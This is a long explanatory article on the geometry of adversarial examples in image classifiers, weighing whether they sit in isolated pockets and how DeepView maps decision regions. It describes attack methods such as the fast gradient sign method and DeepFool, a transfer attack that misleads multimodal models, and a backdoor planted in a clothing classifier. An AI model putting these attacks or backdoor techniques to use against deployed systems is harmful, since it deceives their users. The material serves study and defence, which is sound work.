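# Adversarial examples as islands in a classifier's decision regions, and what visualizations of them show

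## Decision regions, adversarial examples and three meanings of "island"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a new label, although a person would keep the old one. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in neural networks, and researchers have since measured it mostly in image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "dog" or "pillow". In a typical case, reproduced in the introductory essay *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, a network that recognises a photograph of a coffeepot labels it "macaw" after each colour value changes by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.

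In two-dimensional pictures of a classifier, with one colour for each label, such an input often sits in a small spot of the wrong colour surrounded by the right colour, like an island. We need a few geometric definitions to ask precisely whether an island also exists in the classifier's input space.

### Images as points, labels as regions

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so an image of n by m pixels can be treated as a point with 3nm coordinates. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels and have 3,072 coordinates. For ImageNet, a much larger collection that researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes, the standard input measures 224 by 224 pixels and has 150,528 coordinates. Researchers commonly rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1. Almost every point in the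 space of possible images is random static, and recognisable photographs take up a tiny fraction of it.

A classifier computes one score for each class, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, and its label for the input x is the class with the highest score. The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that get its label. Between two neighbouring regions i and j runs the decision boundary, where the two classes tie for the highest score:

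F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0.

The classifier assigns class i on the side of the boundary where F is positive and class j on the side where F is negative. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) uses these definitions, and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) describes the boundary the same way. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space around it. In three-dimensional space it would be a curved sheet, but for a CIFAR-10 classifier it has 3,071 dimensions, so nobody can look at it directly.

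### How small a change is enough

Two measures of distance are common in this field. L2 distance is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. The same alteration can have very different sizes under the two measures. If every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image shifts by 8/255, a common limit in experiments, the L-infinity distance is about 0.03, but the L2 distance is about 1.74 because it combines 3,072 small shifts.

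The perturbation r(x) is the smallest change to an image x, measured in L2 distance, that changes its label. Its length is the distance from x to the nearest point on the decision boundary. Where the boundary is smooth, r(x) meets it at a right angle, because a slanted path would be longer.

Computing r(x) exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so researchers use attacks, procedures that search for a short change that changes the classifier's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. It computes whether raising or lowering each coordinate would increase the classifier's error, then moves every coordinate by the same small amount ε in that direction. With ε = 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, this gave a convolutional network (the usual design for images at the time)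 an error rate of 87.15%.

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is slower and much closer to the true minimum. It replaces the boundary with a flat approximation, steps straight to that, draws a new approximation from the new position, and continues until the label changes. If the boundary between two classes really is flat, so that F(x) = w·x + b for some fixed list of weights w, a single step gives the exact answer:

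r(x) = −F(x) w / ‖w‖².

DeepFool perturbations averaged 2.3% and 3.0% of the image's L2 length on two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.27% and 0.19% on two ImageNet networks. The fast gradient sign method needed perturbations roughly four to twenty-five times as long on the same four networks. All such figures are upper limits on the distance to the boundary, because there may be a nearer crossing than the one an attack finds.

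The best-studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current classifier and trains it to label them correctly. This helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet classifiers trained this way. The best labels 79.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.3% when an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 4/255.

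Large multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, are vulnerable too. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images by at most 8/255 per coordinate, without access to the internals of the models they attacked. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, gave a description matching a different picture, chosen by the attacker, in an average of 47.7% of trials.

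### Why random noise does so little

The same image classifiers tolerate random noise well. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the length of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label with the distance needed to change it in a random direction. For ImageNet networks, the distance in a random direction is about 400 times as long. In one of the paper's illustrations, both kinds of perturbation make a network label a photograph of a cauliflower "artichoke", but only the random noise is visible.

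If the wrong class occupied only tiny specks near the image, noise would nearly always miss them and a deliberate search could still find them. Something quite different would produce the same result, so the result alone doesn't show that the wrong class is confined to specks.

Suppose a flat boundary divides a space of 150,528 dimensions in half between two classes, and an image lies one unit away from it. A one-unit step straight towards the boundary reaches it. A step in a random direction is spread over all the dimensions, so typically only about 1/388 of its length (388 is the square root of 150,528) is towards or away from the boundary. A random step 100 units long therefore crosses the boundary only about once in 19,000 tries, even though the other class fills half the space.

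Fawzi and colleagues proved that this square-root rule holds for flat boundaries, up to a constant factor, and for curved ones that bend gently enough. They also tested a more general version, in which the attacker can search freely within m randomly chosen directions out of d. The shortest successful change should then be √(d/m) times as long as r(x). On four networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the average measured length came within 10% of the prediction. This is good evidence that boundaries close to natural images bend gently, at least in networks of that period. It also means that the fact that noise around a natural image is harmless is not, on its own, evidence for islands.

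### Three senses of "island"

Part of the trouble is that "island" can mean three different things, and a classifier can have one kind without the others.

An *isolated component* is a piece of a decision region that no continuous path within the region joins to the rest. A region without such pieces is path-connected, meaning that a path within it can join any two of its points. An isolated component is an "island" in the strictest sense, and a single path from a piece to the rest of the region, however long, shows that the piece is not isolated.

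A *pocket* is a place where the original class (the label before the change) surrounds the adversarial class (the label after it) in most directions, whether or not a narrow passage connects the pocket to the rest of the adversarial class. "Most" is imprecise, and whether a place counts as a pocket can depend on how far one looks. A point just inside a large region has its own class nearby and the neighbouring class further off on one side only, whereas a point in a pocket has the original class a short distance away in almost every direction.

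A *patch* is a spot of one colour inside another in a two-dimensional picture. The two main kinds of picture are slices and decision maps. A slice shows the labels on a flat plane cut through the input space, often one that contains both an image and its adversarial version, and it preserves distances within that plane. A decision map starts from a flat plot of the data. A function called an inverse projection assigns a full-dimensional input to each pixel of the plot, and the pixel takes the colour of that input's label. DeepView is one such method. Paiton and colleagues prefer slices because flattening the data onto a plot distorts distances and can put quite different inputs in the same spot. But slices can also mislead viewers about islands.

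Three dimensions are enough to see how. Let the inputs be points (x, y, z). Class B consists of everything with z > 1, plus a thin tube of radius 0.1 that runs down the z-axis from there to z = −1. Class A is the rest. Scores that produce exactly these regions are easy to write down, for instance with

f_B − f_A = max( z − 1, min( 0.1 − √(x² + y²), z + 1 ) ),

which is positive inside B and negative inside A.

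The input (0.15, 0, 0) belongs to A. Most of B lies a full unit above it, but the wall of the tube is only 0.05 away, so moving the input sideways toward the tube by slightly more than that changes its label. The slice z = 0 contains both the original input and the altered one. In this slice, B appears as an island, a small disc in a plane that otherwise belongs entirely to A.

In the full space, though, B is connected. A path from the middle of the disc straight up the tube stays in B all the way to the region above z = 1, although it leaves the slice immediately. The slice y = 0, which runs along the tube, shows B as a narrow strip extending down from a large area, with no isolated patch.

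The disc does lie in a pocket. A point at distance 0.5 from the origin in a random direction belongs to A 98% of the time, because only directions within about 11.5 degrees of the tube's axis stay inside B. The patch in the slice z = 0 therefore marks a real pocket, but there is no isolated component.

If we reassign the stretch of tube between z = 0.4 and z = 0.6 from B to A, the lower part of the tube becomes an isolated component of B in the strictest sense, but the slice z = 0 doesn't change at all. We therefore can't tell from the slice whether the lower part of the tube is connected to the rest of B.

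A slice can therefore show that two spots of B are connected in the full space, but not that they are disconnected. Any path within the slice is also a path in the full space, while spots that look separate may be joined by a path outside the slice. The slice in this example left out only one direction, whereas a two-dimensional slice through the input space of a CIFAR-10 classifier leaves out 3,070.

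Flat drawings give the opposite impression, because on paper a spot surrounded by another colour is cut off from the rest of its own colour. *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* supposes that each classification region is "likely broken up into many disjoint components", and presents this next to two-dimensional sketches that it warns real boundaries would hardly resemble. The supposition may be true of some network, but a closed outline in a drawing is not evidence for it.

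### What is in dispute

The toy example shows only what is possible. Researchers have defended three views about real networks. The first is that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets scattered through a region that otherwise belongs to the original class. The second is that they belong to broad, continuous regions whose boundaries run very close to natural images, as the flat wall did. The third is that the islands are artifacts of the visualization, either because a plane cuts across a larger region or because an inverse projection places inputs side by side that are not neighbors in the full space.

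These views are partly compatible. The tube is both a pocket and part of a large connected region, and it looks like a separate disc because of the slice chosen. Someone who calls it "isolated" may be describing its surroundings correctly but missing its connection to the rest of the region, so the evidence has to be sorted by what each experiment measured.

The views differ on three questions. The first is whether a continuous path can connect an adversarial example to ordinary members of the adversarial class without the label changing along the way. The second is how many independent directions the adversarial region extends in and how much of the space near an image it fills, since a thin tube and a vast half-space would both allow such a path. The third is what surrounds the adversarial example itself. If it lies just beyond a flat decision boundary, about half of all random steps from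 it keep the adversarial label, even quite long ones, but from the middle of a narrow tube, nearly all but the shortest steps lead back to the original class.

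## The case that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets

The idea of pockets is as old as the discovery of adversarial examples in neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign l to x + r. They approximated it by searching for an r that minimised

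c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the network assigns the label l, and the number c sets how heavily the size of the change counts.

The search found an adversarial example for every image tested, in every network. On AlexNet, an early and influential ImageNet network, the typical change per pixel was 0.0065, less than two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 grey pixels, changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy on its own training images from 100% to zero. With random noise about fifteen times as large, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

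Szegedy and colleagues suggested a possible explanation for this contrast: adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling seldom hits. The set of such inputs might have extremely low probability and yet be "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that nearly every test image has one close by. They added that they didn't know how often adversarial inputs occur. A flat boundary would also produce the contrast with random noise, so the contrast doesn't settle whether adversarial examples lie in pockets.

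### From rational numbers to open pockets

The rational numbers are the fractions, such as 1/2 or −7/3. Every interval on the number line contains some, yet together they take up no length, so a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being rational. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy between adversarial examples and rational numbers into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational one wrong. Its accuracy on random numbers is 100%, but there are errors arbitrarily close to every number it gets right.

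No ordinary neural network can behave like this, because its scores are continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the input changes them by an arbitrarily small amount. Suppose the wrong class leads by an amount g at some input, and the lead can change by at most L per unit of distance. Then every input closer than g/L also gets the wrong label. Each adversarial example is therefore surrounded by a ball of others that extends in every dimension, so a pocket can't be a single point.

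Szegedy and colleagues' calculations show that AlexNet is continuous. They worked out the most that each of eight layers can magnify a change in its input. These limits range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, leaving out AlexNet's normalisation layers, whose limit is also finite. With that value, a lead of 1 guarantees a ball with a radius of roughly one millionth. The real ball may be vastly larger, because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer. When they call such networks "fairly discontinuous" in their abstract, they can only mean that the scores are steep.

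Open pockets can't be dense in the strict sense either. Most image networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A network of weighted sums and such units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided cells, and its scores are linear within each cell. The inputs that get any particular label therefore form finitely many flat-sided solids. These solids can come arbitrarily close to every point of a neighbourhood only if they fill it, except for the walls between them.

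The remaining, more modest proposal is that there are many small pockets, each with some volume, and that nearly every natural image is close to one.

Another experiment by Szegedy and colleagues limits how small the pockets could be. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half of MNIST and a third on the other half, then altered test images until the first network got all of them wrong. The second network got 26.2% of the altered images wrong and the third got 5.9% wrong, compared with about 2.5% under random noise of the same size. They then enlarged each change while keeping its direction, raising the average size from 0.062 to 0.1 per pixel. The first network still got every image wrong, and the error rates of the other two rose to 98% and 43%. If the pockets were much smaller than their distance from the original images, many of the enlarged changes should have moved the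 images past them, to where the network gives the original label again.

### Low density and fractured boundaries

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) has three sketches of where an adversarial example might lie relative to the training data. One of them shows a pocket, credited to Szegedy. The pocket is a hollow in the surface formed by the adversarial class's own data, and the adversarial example inside it is close to that surface but far from the decision boundary. The example is therefore deep inside its own decision region, which is nearly the opposite of being on an island. The sketch is also only an illustration, whereas the pocket on a DeepView map comes from a real classifier's labels.

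The paper's measurements concern density. For each input, Feinman and colleagues took the activations φ(x) of the network's last hidden layer and compared them with those of the training images x_i in the class that the network had assigned:

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ² ).

The sum is large when many training images of that class are nearby, and σ sets how close they must be to add much to it. They assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the low-dimensional surface near which natural inputs are supposed to lie, so they expected low values. On MNIST, between 90.5% and 98.5% of adversarial examples had a lower density than the original image, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the range was 70.1% to 98.8%.

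They then combined density with an estimate of the network's uncertainty, which they made by randomly switching off units and measuring how much the output varied. The resulting detector rated a randomly chosen adversarial example as more likely to be adversarial than a randomly chosen normal or noisy image 92.6% of the time on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of house-number photos.

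This is good evidence that few training images resemble adversarial examples, at least as the last layer represents them. It tells us little about the shape of the region around them, because an enormous region containing no natural images would also have low density. Some of the same results count against very small pockets. One attack had two versions. The first stopped as soon as the label changed, and the second continued well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the first changed the images by an average L2 distance of 0.48 and the second by 2.14, and the network labelled only 0.57% of the images correctly under each. For 96% of the images altered by the second version, the uncertainty estimate was no higher than for the original. The attack corrects its direction at every step, so it could have followed a narrow, winding region, but it was still able to go more than four times as far as it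 needed to change the label.

Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, make the bolder claim that the boundary is "highly fractured", with small cracks of wrong labels around every image. They trained ten copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST from different random starting points. They attacked the first copy on an image of the digit 1 until they had at least 80 to 100 adversarial examples with the same wrong label, and recorded the range of each altered pixel's values. The pixels with the widest ranges define a box. Within it, those pixels vary over their ranges and all the others keep their original values. They drew 1,000 random images from each box and ran them through all ten networks.

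| Attack and wrong label | Pixels that vary | L2 distance from the original | Errors, attacked network | Errors, other nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonFool, 2 | 60 | 4.9–5.7 | 0% | 0–100% |
| Pointwise, 8 | 35 | 5.2–14.8 | 80.9% | 48–97.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 6 | 150 | 7.3–8.4 | 0% | 0–100% |
| Basic iterative, 7 | 380 | 8.2–9.1 | 78.2% | 0% |
| Fast gradient sign, 2 | 375 | 14.3–14.4 | 91.5% | 0% |
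| Moment iterative, 0 | 230 | 21.3–22.6 | 99.6% | 0–100% |

Some boxes consist almost entirely of inputs that the attacked network misclassifies and the other nine networks classify correctly. Adversarial examples can therefore occupy whole volumes of input space, and where these volumes lie can depend on the network's random initialization.

The measurements do not show that the boxes are cracks. The boxes have fewer dimensions than the input space because Shu and colleagues held the remaining pixels fixed, and they did not sample just beyond the walls to find where the wrong label ends. It is also unclear whether the boxes are near the image. In a diagram of the cracks around this digit, Shu and colleagues set the radius of the neighbourhood at 6. Only the NewtonFool box lies entirely within that distance, and the attacked network labelled every sample in that box correctly. The scale of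 the distances is also uncertain, because some of those reported for the original attacks are above 28, the largest possible between two MNIST images with pixels from 0 to 1.

They also conjecture that the wrongly labelled regions around images have fewer dimensions than the input space and therefore zero total probability. They further conjecture that the network's function is discontinuous at the edges of these regions, and perhaps inside some of them.

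The discontinuity conjecture is inconsistent with how the networks compute their scores. LeNet and MobileNet, which Shu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, consist of weighted sums, rectified units, pooling and similar steps. Each step is continuous, so the scores are too. (A network with a hard threshold or a rounding step could be an exception.) Shu and colleagues define the output as the label alone, which does jump at every decision boundary. But this happens even in a classifier with one straight boundary and no cracks, so jumps in the label don't show that a classifier has cracks.

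Continuity also rules out wrong-labelled regions with fewer dimensions than the input space, except where two classes tie exactly. The regions could still have zero probability because natural images never fall in them, but that would be equally true of a vast region off the data manifold.

### Wrong labels that a classifier memorises

Tanay and Griffin questioned why a network would create pockets in the first place. One good answer is that some training labels are wrong. If the training set contains a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", a classifier that fits its training data perfectly must classify that photograph as "dog", even if it classifies everything around it as "cat".

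The simplest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. Suppose there is a training point at every whole-number position in a plane, and all are labelled A except (0, 0), which is wrongly labelled B. An input gets the label B when (0, 0) is its closest training point, so the region of B is a square of side 1 centred on (0, 0). Every path out of the square crosses into A, so it's an isolated component, not just a pocket. The four direct neighbours of (0, 0), such as (1, 0), are correctly labelled, but each has an adversarial example just over 0.5 away. For (1, 1) the distance is about 0.71.

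With many such squares, most inputs can be near an error even though the errors cover little of the plane. Suppose that 1% of the unit squares in a very large grid, chosen at random, have the wrong label. The classifier then errs on 1% of random inputs, but about 63% of all inputs lie within 5 units of a wrong square, and about 97% lie within 10.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, proved a general result of this kind for classifiers that fit every training label exactly but whose answers still approach those of the best possible classifier as the training data grow. They assumed that every part of the input space has some chance of a wrong label. As the training set grows, the share of inputs on which such a classifier disagrees with the best one shrinks towards zero. Yet for any distance, however small, a large enough training set makes it as likely as desired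 that every input has a disagreement within that distance. They proved this by covering the space with small balls and taking enough training data for each ball to contain a wrongly labelled point.

This comes close to a rigorous version of the rational-number analogy. The errors become dense only as the training set grows without bound. With any finite training set, they surround a finite number of wrongly labelled points, each with what Belkin and colleagues call a small "basin of attraction". The basin's size depends on how the classifier fills the gaps between training points. They compare two rules on a simplex, the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, with one wrongly labelled corner. Nearest neighbour mislabels about 1/d of the volume, while a rule that blends the corner labels linearly mislabels only 1/2^d. In ten dimensions, those fractions are about a tenth and roughly a thousandth.

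Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, asked how much training data the effect needs. They assumed that the data fall into a number of clumps of radius ρ, each belonging to one class. Once every clump contains a wrong label, any classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial example within 2ρ of every input in a clump. For k equally common clumps and a share η of wrong labels, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of training examples is at least

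(k/η) · log(k/δ).

With 100 clumps, 1% wrong labels and a required probability of 95%, that comes to about 76,000 examples.

One experiment tested the idea on a deliberately simple problem. Its 4,000 training images were made by adding random noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1, and some of their labels were then swapped. With strong noise, a small network trained on these images could tell the copies apart well enough to memorise the swapped labels. Over a range of swap rates, its error on new images stayed near zero, while its error under attack rose sharply. With weak noise, the network couldn't memorise the swapped labels, and both errors stayed low.

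Sanyal and colleagues also reduced the activations before the last layer to two dimensions and plotted them. Most adversarial examples lay close to training images with the corresponding wrong label, and there were far fewer of them early in training, before the network had fitted those labels. This links the attacks to memorised errors, but the plot shows distances inside the network, so it doesn't reveal the shape of any region in the input space. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) supports the link with theoretical results showing that fitting noisy data can make a model extremely vulnerable even when the true rule behind the data is robust.

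Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the training images in the full MNIST set. Ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training failed to fit 997 images, 994 of them from the relabelled group. But that group would contain about 9,000 of the 60,000 training images, so even adversarial training fitted most of the wrong labels. The researchers also found real labelling errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they say memorised errors account for only part of the vulnerability of real classifiers.

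### Fragments in slices

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues looked for the effect of wrong labels directly in the input space. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, in widths from k = 1 to the standard k = 64, either on the original CIFAR-10 labels or with 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. They then took flat slices of the input space, each passing through three CIFAR-10 images, and counted the separate single-label areas in each slice. Their fragmentation score is the average count over 1,000 slices. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) later extended this count to the inner layers of networks.

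With the wrong labels, the score peaked sharply near k = 10, where the network is just large enough to fit all its training data. The slices broke up into many small areas, even around three correctly labelled images of the same class. By k = 20, the slices were less fragmented and had smoother boundaries. With the original labels, the score peaked only slightly, near k = 7.

Somepalli and colleagues found that wide networks fit almost all the wrong labels with far fewer fragments than networks at k = 10. Most fragments at k = 10 are therefore unnecessary for memorisation, so they should not each be read as an island around a memorised error. Their positions also varied from one training run to the next. The wrongly labelled images sat right beside a boundary at k = 10 and near the middle of their own areas at k = 64. Somepalli and colleagues also measured how far one can move from an image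 in random directions before the predicted label changes. Around wrongly labelled images, this distance grew with width beyond k = 10, so the areas around memorised errors grew while errors on new images became rarer.

The fragments are patches in a slice, so two of them may join outside it, as in the tube example. Checking whether they do requires searching for a path through the full space, as in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026). Somepalli and colleagues also found large uniform areas in slices through images with shuffled pixels, which are far from any natural photograph, so fragmentation isn't a general feature of the input space.

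### From a grid to thousands of dimensions

The square island on the grid depends on having correctly labelled points on all sides. In general, a nearest-neighbour cell is bounded only if its training point lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. To see why, suppose that p lies outside the convex hull of the other points. Then there is a direction u, of length 1, in which p is further out than every other training point q, so that u·(p − q) is positive. After moving a distance t from p in that direction, the squared distance to p is t², and the squared distance to q is

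t² + 2t u·(p − q) + ‖p − q‖²,

which is always larger. The point p remains the nearest one forever, and its cell has no end on that side. (Pixel limits would cut the cell off at the edge of the range of possible images, but no other class closes it.)

Most points of a large data set in a plane are inside the hull, but in thousands of dimensions very few are, unless the data set is astronomically large. For example, 50,000 training points might each have 3,072 independent coordinates drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical point is then about 55 units from the centre, while the furthest of the other points extends only 4 to 5 units in that direction. Essentially every point is therefore outside the hull of the others, and its cell is unbounded.

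In this setting a wrong label doesn't create an isolated component. The midpoint between two training points is about 39 units from each of them and about 68 from any other training point, so the straight line from a wrongly labelled B point to any genuine B point passes only through their two cells and never leaves B. The correctly labelled points are also in little danger, because the wrong cell begins about 39 units away from them instead of 0.5. These figures don't carry over to CIFAR-10, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly related, whereas the coordinates here are independent random numbers. But they show how much the picture of a small enclosed square depends on having only two dimensions.

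Similarly, Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved without the assumption about clumps that wrong labels make any interpolating classifier vulnerable once the training set is large enough. For MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, their guarantee would need about 10^784 examples, although the effect is already strong in experiments with 50,000. They also proved that no general theorem can do much better. When points are spread evenly over a sphere of high dimension d, some classifier can fit as many as 1.01^d of them, including those with wrong labels, and remain robust almost everywhere. It makes a tiny exception around each wrongly labelled point, and the points are too far apart for these exceptions to affect robustness much.

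The vulnerability seen in practice must therefore come from how real networks label the space around a wrongly labelled point, and Paleka and Sanyal constructed an example of how this could happen. All the data lie on a line within a plane, and each wrongly labelled point sits in a T-shaped region. The narrow stem of the T crosses the line at that point, while its wide head lies just above many correctly labelled points. The wrong label covers almost none of the line, but a small step off the line into the head changes the label of any point beneath it. They present the T as an illustration, not an exact account of neural networks. It suggests that memorising one label may produce a broad, flat region next to the data instead of a compact pocket.

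The kind of labelling error also matters. Paleka and Sanyal trained one network on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong, and another on labels with random errors at the same rate. Both networks fitted all their training labels. The one with random errors was clearly easier to attack, but the one with human errors was almost as robust as a network trained on the standard labels. Most of the human errors were on unusual images, which have few other images close enough to be made vulnerable. Islands may therefore form around memorised errors, but ordinary human mistakes account for little of the vulnerability of CIFAR-10 classifiers.

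## How DeepView maps a classifier in two dimensions, and the pocket it showed

Memorised labels are one possible source of pockets, but in *DeepView*, Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2020) found what looks like a pocket around an image that the network was not trained on. They plotted 300 small photographs and one adversarial example on a plane and coloured the plane by the network's labels. The adversarial example, a ship that the network labels "car", sits in a patch of the car colour surrounded by the ship colour. What this patch shows about the full input space depends on how the colours were computed.

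If inputs had only two coordinates, we could run the classifier across the whole plane and colour each point by its label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and trying just ten values for each would take 10^3072 images. DeepView therefore uses only one image per pixel of a two-dimensional plot. It measures distances between a few hundred images in a way that depends on the classifier, and places the images on a plane with close ones near each other. It then generates an image for each remaining pixel and colours every pixel by the label the classifier gives its image.

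### A distance that depends on the classifier

Plain L2 distance between photographs mostly reflects things like brightness and background. DeepView adds a second ingredient, the change in the classifier's output. For an input x, the output f(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The Jensen-Shannon distance between two such lists p and q is

d_JS(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ), with m = (p + q)/2.

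Here KL(p‖m) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one list of probabilities differs from another. It is the sum over all classes c of p_c · log(p_c/m_c). The distance is 0 if the two outputs are equal and, with natural logarithms, about 0.83 if the network is certain of a different class for each input.

This can't distinguish two ships in the same part of the ship region from two ships with a stretch of "car" between them, because the outputs match in both cases. DeepView therefore adds up the changes along the way. It takes n equal steps along the straight line from x to y, through the points p_0 = x, p_1, …, p_n = y, and computes

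d(x, y) = Σ [ (1 − λ) · d_JS( f(p_{i−1}), f(p_i) ) + λ · ‖p_{i−1} − p_i‖ ].

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary distance counts relative to change in the classifier's output. In a toy example, Schulz and colleagues measured a length of 0.06 between two neighbouring points of one class, 0.6 from one of them to a point of the other class, and 1.01 to a point of the same class on the far side of the other class.

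Schulz and colleagues define the distance between x and y as the length of the shortest continuous path between them. Nobody can search all paths through 3,072 dimensions for every pair of images, so the program follows only the straight one. An earlier version of the paper (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) points out that, without the ordinary-distance term, the shortest-path distance between two inputs would be zero exactly when some path joins them along which the output never changes. Such a distance would be directly relevant to whether an adversarial example is an isolated component.

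In the tube example from the first section, a straight line from the middle of the tube, (0, 0, 0), to the point (5, 0, 2) in the main part of class B leaves the tube almost at once, runs through class A, and re-enters B at a height of 1. DeepView's sum along this line includes two boundary crossings, although a path up the tube and then across would include none. The map would therefore tend to place the two points far apart, even though they belong to one connected region.

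The steps are also coarse, so a band of another class that fits between two consecutive steps adds nothing to the distance. The public implementation, *DeepView* by LucaHermes on GitHub, uses n = 5 by default, which gives four intermediate images per pair. With 301 images there are 45,150 pairs, so even this takes about 180,000 runs of the network.

### From distances to a plot, and from the plot back to images

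To place the images on a plane, DeepView uses UMAP, a popular method for flattening data. UMAP turns each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

v_{i|j} = exp( −max( d(x_i, x_j)² − r_i, 0 ) / σ_i ).

r_i is the squared distance from x_i to its nearest neighbour, and σ_i adapts to how crowded the points around x_i are. UMAP merges v_{i|j} and v_{j|i} into a single similarity for each pair, defines a similar quantity for positions on the plane, and moves the positions until the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible. Schulz and colleagues count the 30 nearest neighbours of each point as close.

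The term r_i gives every image a similarity of 1 to its nearest neighbour, however distant that neighbour is. An image far from all others is still plotted beside another image, so gaps and widths on the plot do not represent distances in the input space, even approximately.

The next step runs the other way. For a position y on the plane, the inverse projection generates the image

π⁻¹(y) = Σ_i c_i(y) · θ_i, where c_i(y) = (w_i(y)/σ_i) / Σ_j (w_j(y)/σ_j) and w_i(y) = 1 / (1 + a‖y − y_i‖^{2b}).

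Here y_i is the position of image x_i on the plot. The weights c_i are positive and add up to 1, and c_i is larger the closer y_i is to y. The parameter a controls how quickly an image's influence fades with distance, and b is 1. The learned points θ_i have as many coordinates as the images. In the 2019 version, they start equal to the images x_i, and gradient descent adjusts them so that the formula reproduces each original image as closely as possible at its own position.

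Every generated image is thus a blend of images, like a multiple exposure. Two plot coordinates determine each blend, so the generated images form a two-dimensional surface in the input space, as with any continuous inverse projection. The network classifies one blend for each pixel of the plot, by default on a grid of 100 by 100. The pixel's colour shows the predicted class and is stronger where the network's confidence is higher.

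Schulz and colleagues introduce DeepView with a toy classifier that has overfitted a single orange point, and the map shows an orange island around it. The island exists because the classifier bent its boundary to fit that training point. The adversarial ship did not shape the network's boundary, because Schulz and colleagues made it after the weights were fixed and added it only to the map.

### A car among ships

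The network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network that labels 91.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Schulz and colleagues picked 300 test images at random and added one adversarial example, made with the fast gradient sign method. They then zoomed in on the area around it and looked at the images the inverse projection generates at eight marked positions.

Four of these images, at markers 2 to 5, look much alike, and a person would call them all ships. The network labels them, in order, "ship" (100% certainty), "car" (66%), "car" (100%) and "ship" (99%). Schulz and colleagues tentatively interpret the two "car" images as part of a "pocket" enclosed by ships. They link it to the pockets described by Feinman and colleagues, whose sketch, however, shows a pocket far from any decision boundary.

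At marker 1, close to an area of the bird class, the generated image looks like a bird, but the network labels it a ship with very high certainty. At marker 7, in another pocket-like spot, the network labels a ship with an intense blue area above it a "plane", with only 43% certainty. In the 2019 version of the map, the nearest part of the main car area contains an image that is plainly a car, with an orientation, colours and background similar to those of the adversarial ship.

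DeepView has also revealed a real flaw in a network. Schulz and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, by adding a small pattern to some training images of one class and changing their labels. The network still scored 90% on clean test images. On a map of 600 test images, 20 of them with the pattern, part of the trouser area lay unexpectedly close to the bags. The images DeepView generated there were bags with a pattern in the top right corner, which the network labelled "trouser" with 100% certainty. This is good evidence that DeepView can direct a person to images the network treats strangely, but the shape of the region around those images is harder to establish.

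### What the quality scores measure

Three scores measure how faithful a map is. The neighbour score is how often a vote among a plotted image's five nearest neighbours on the plot matches the network's label for that image. The data-point score is the share of images for which the network gives the original and its reconstruction the same label. The held-out score is calculated the same way, but the inverse projection is fitted to 70% of the images and tested on the rest.

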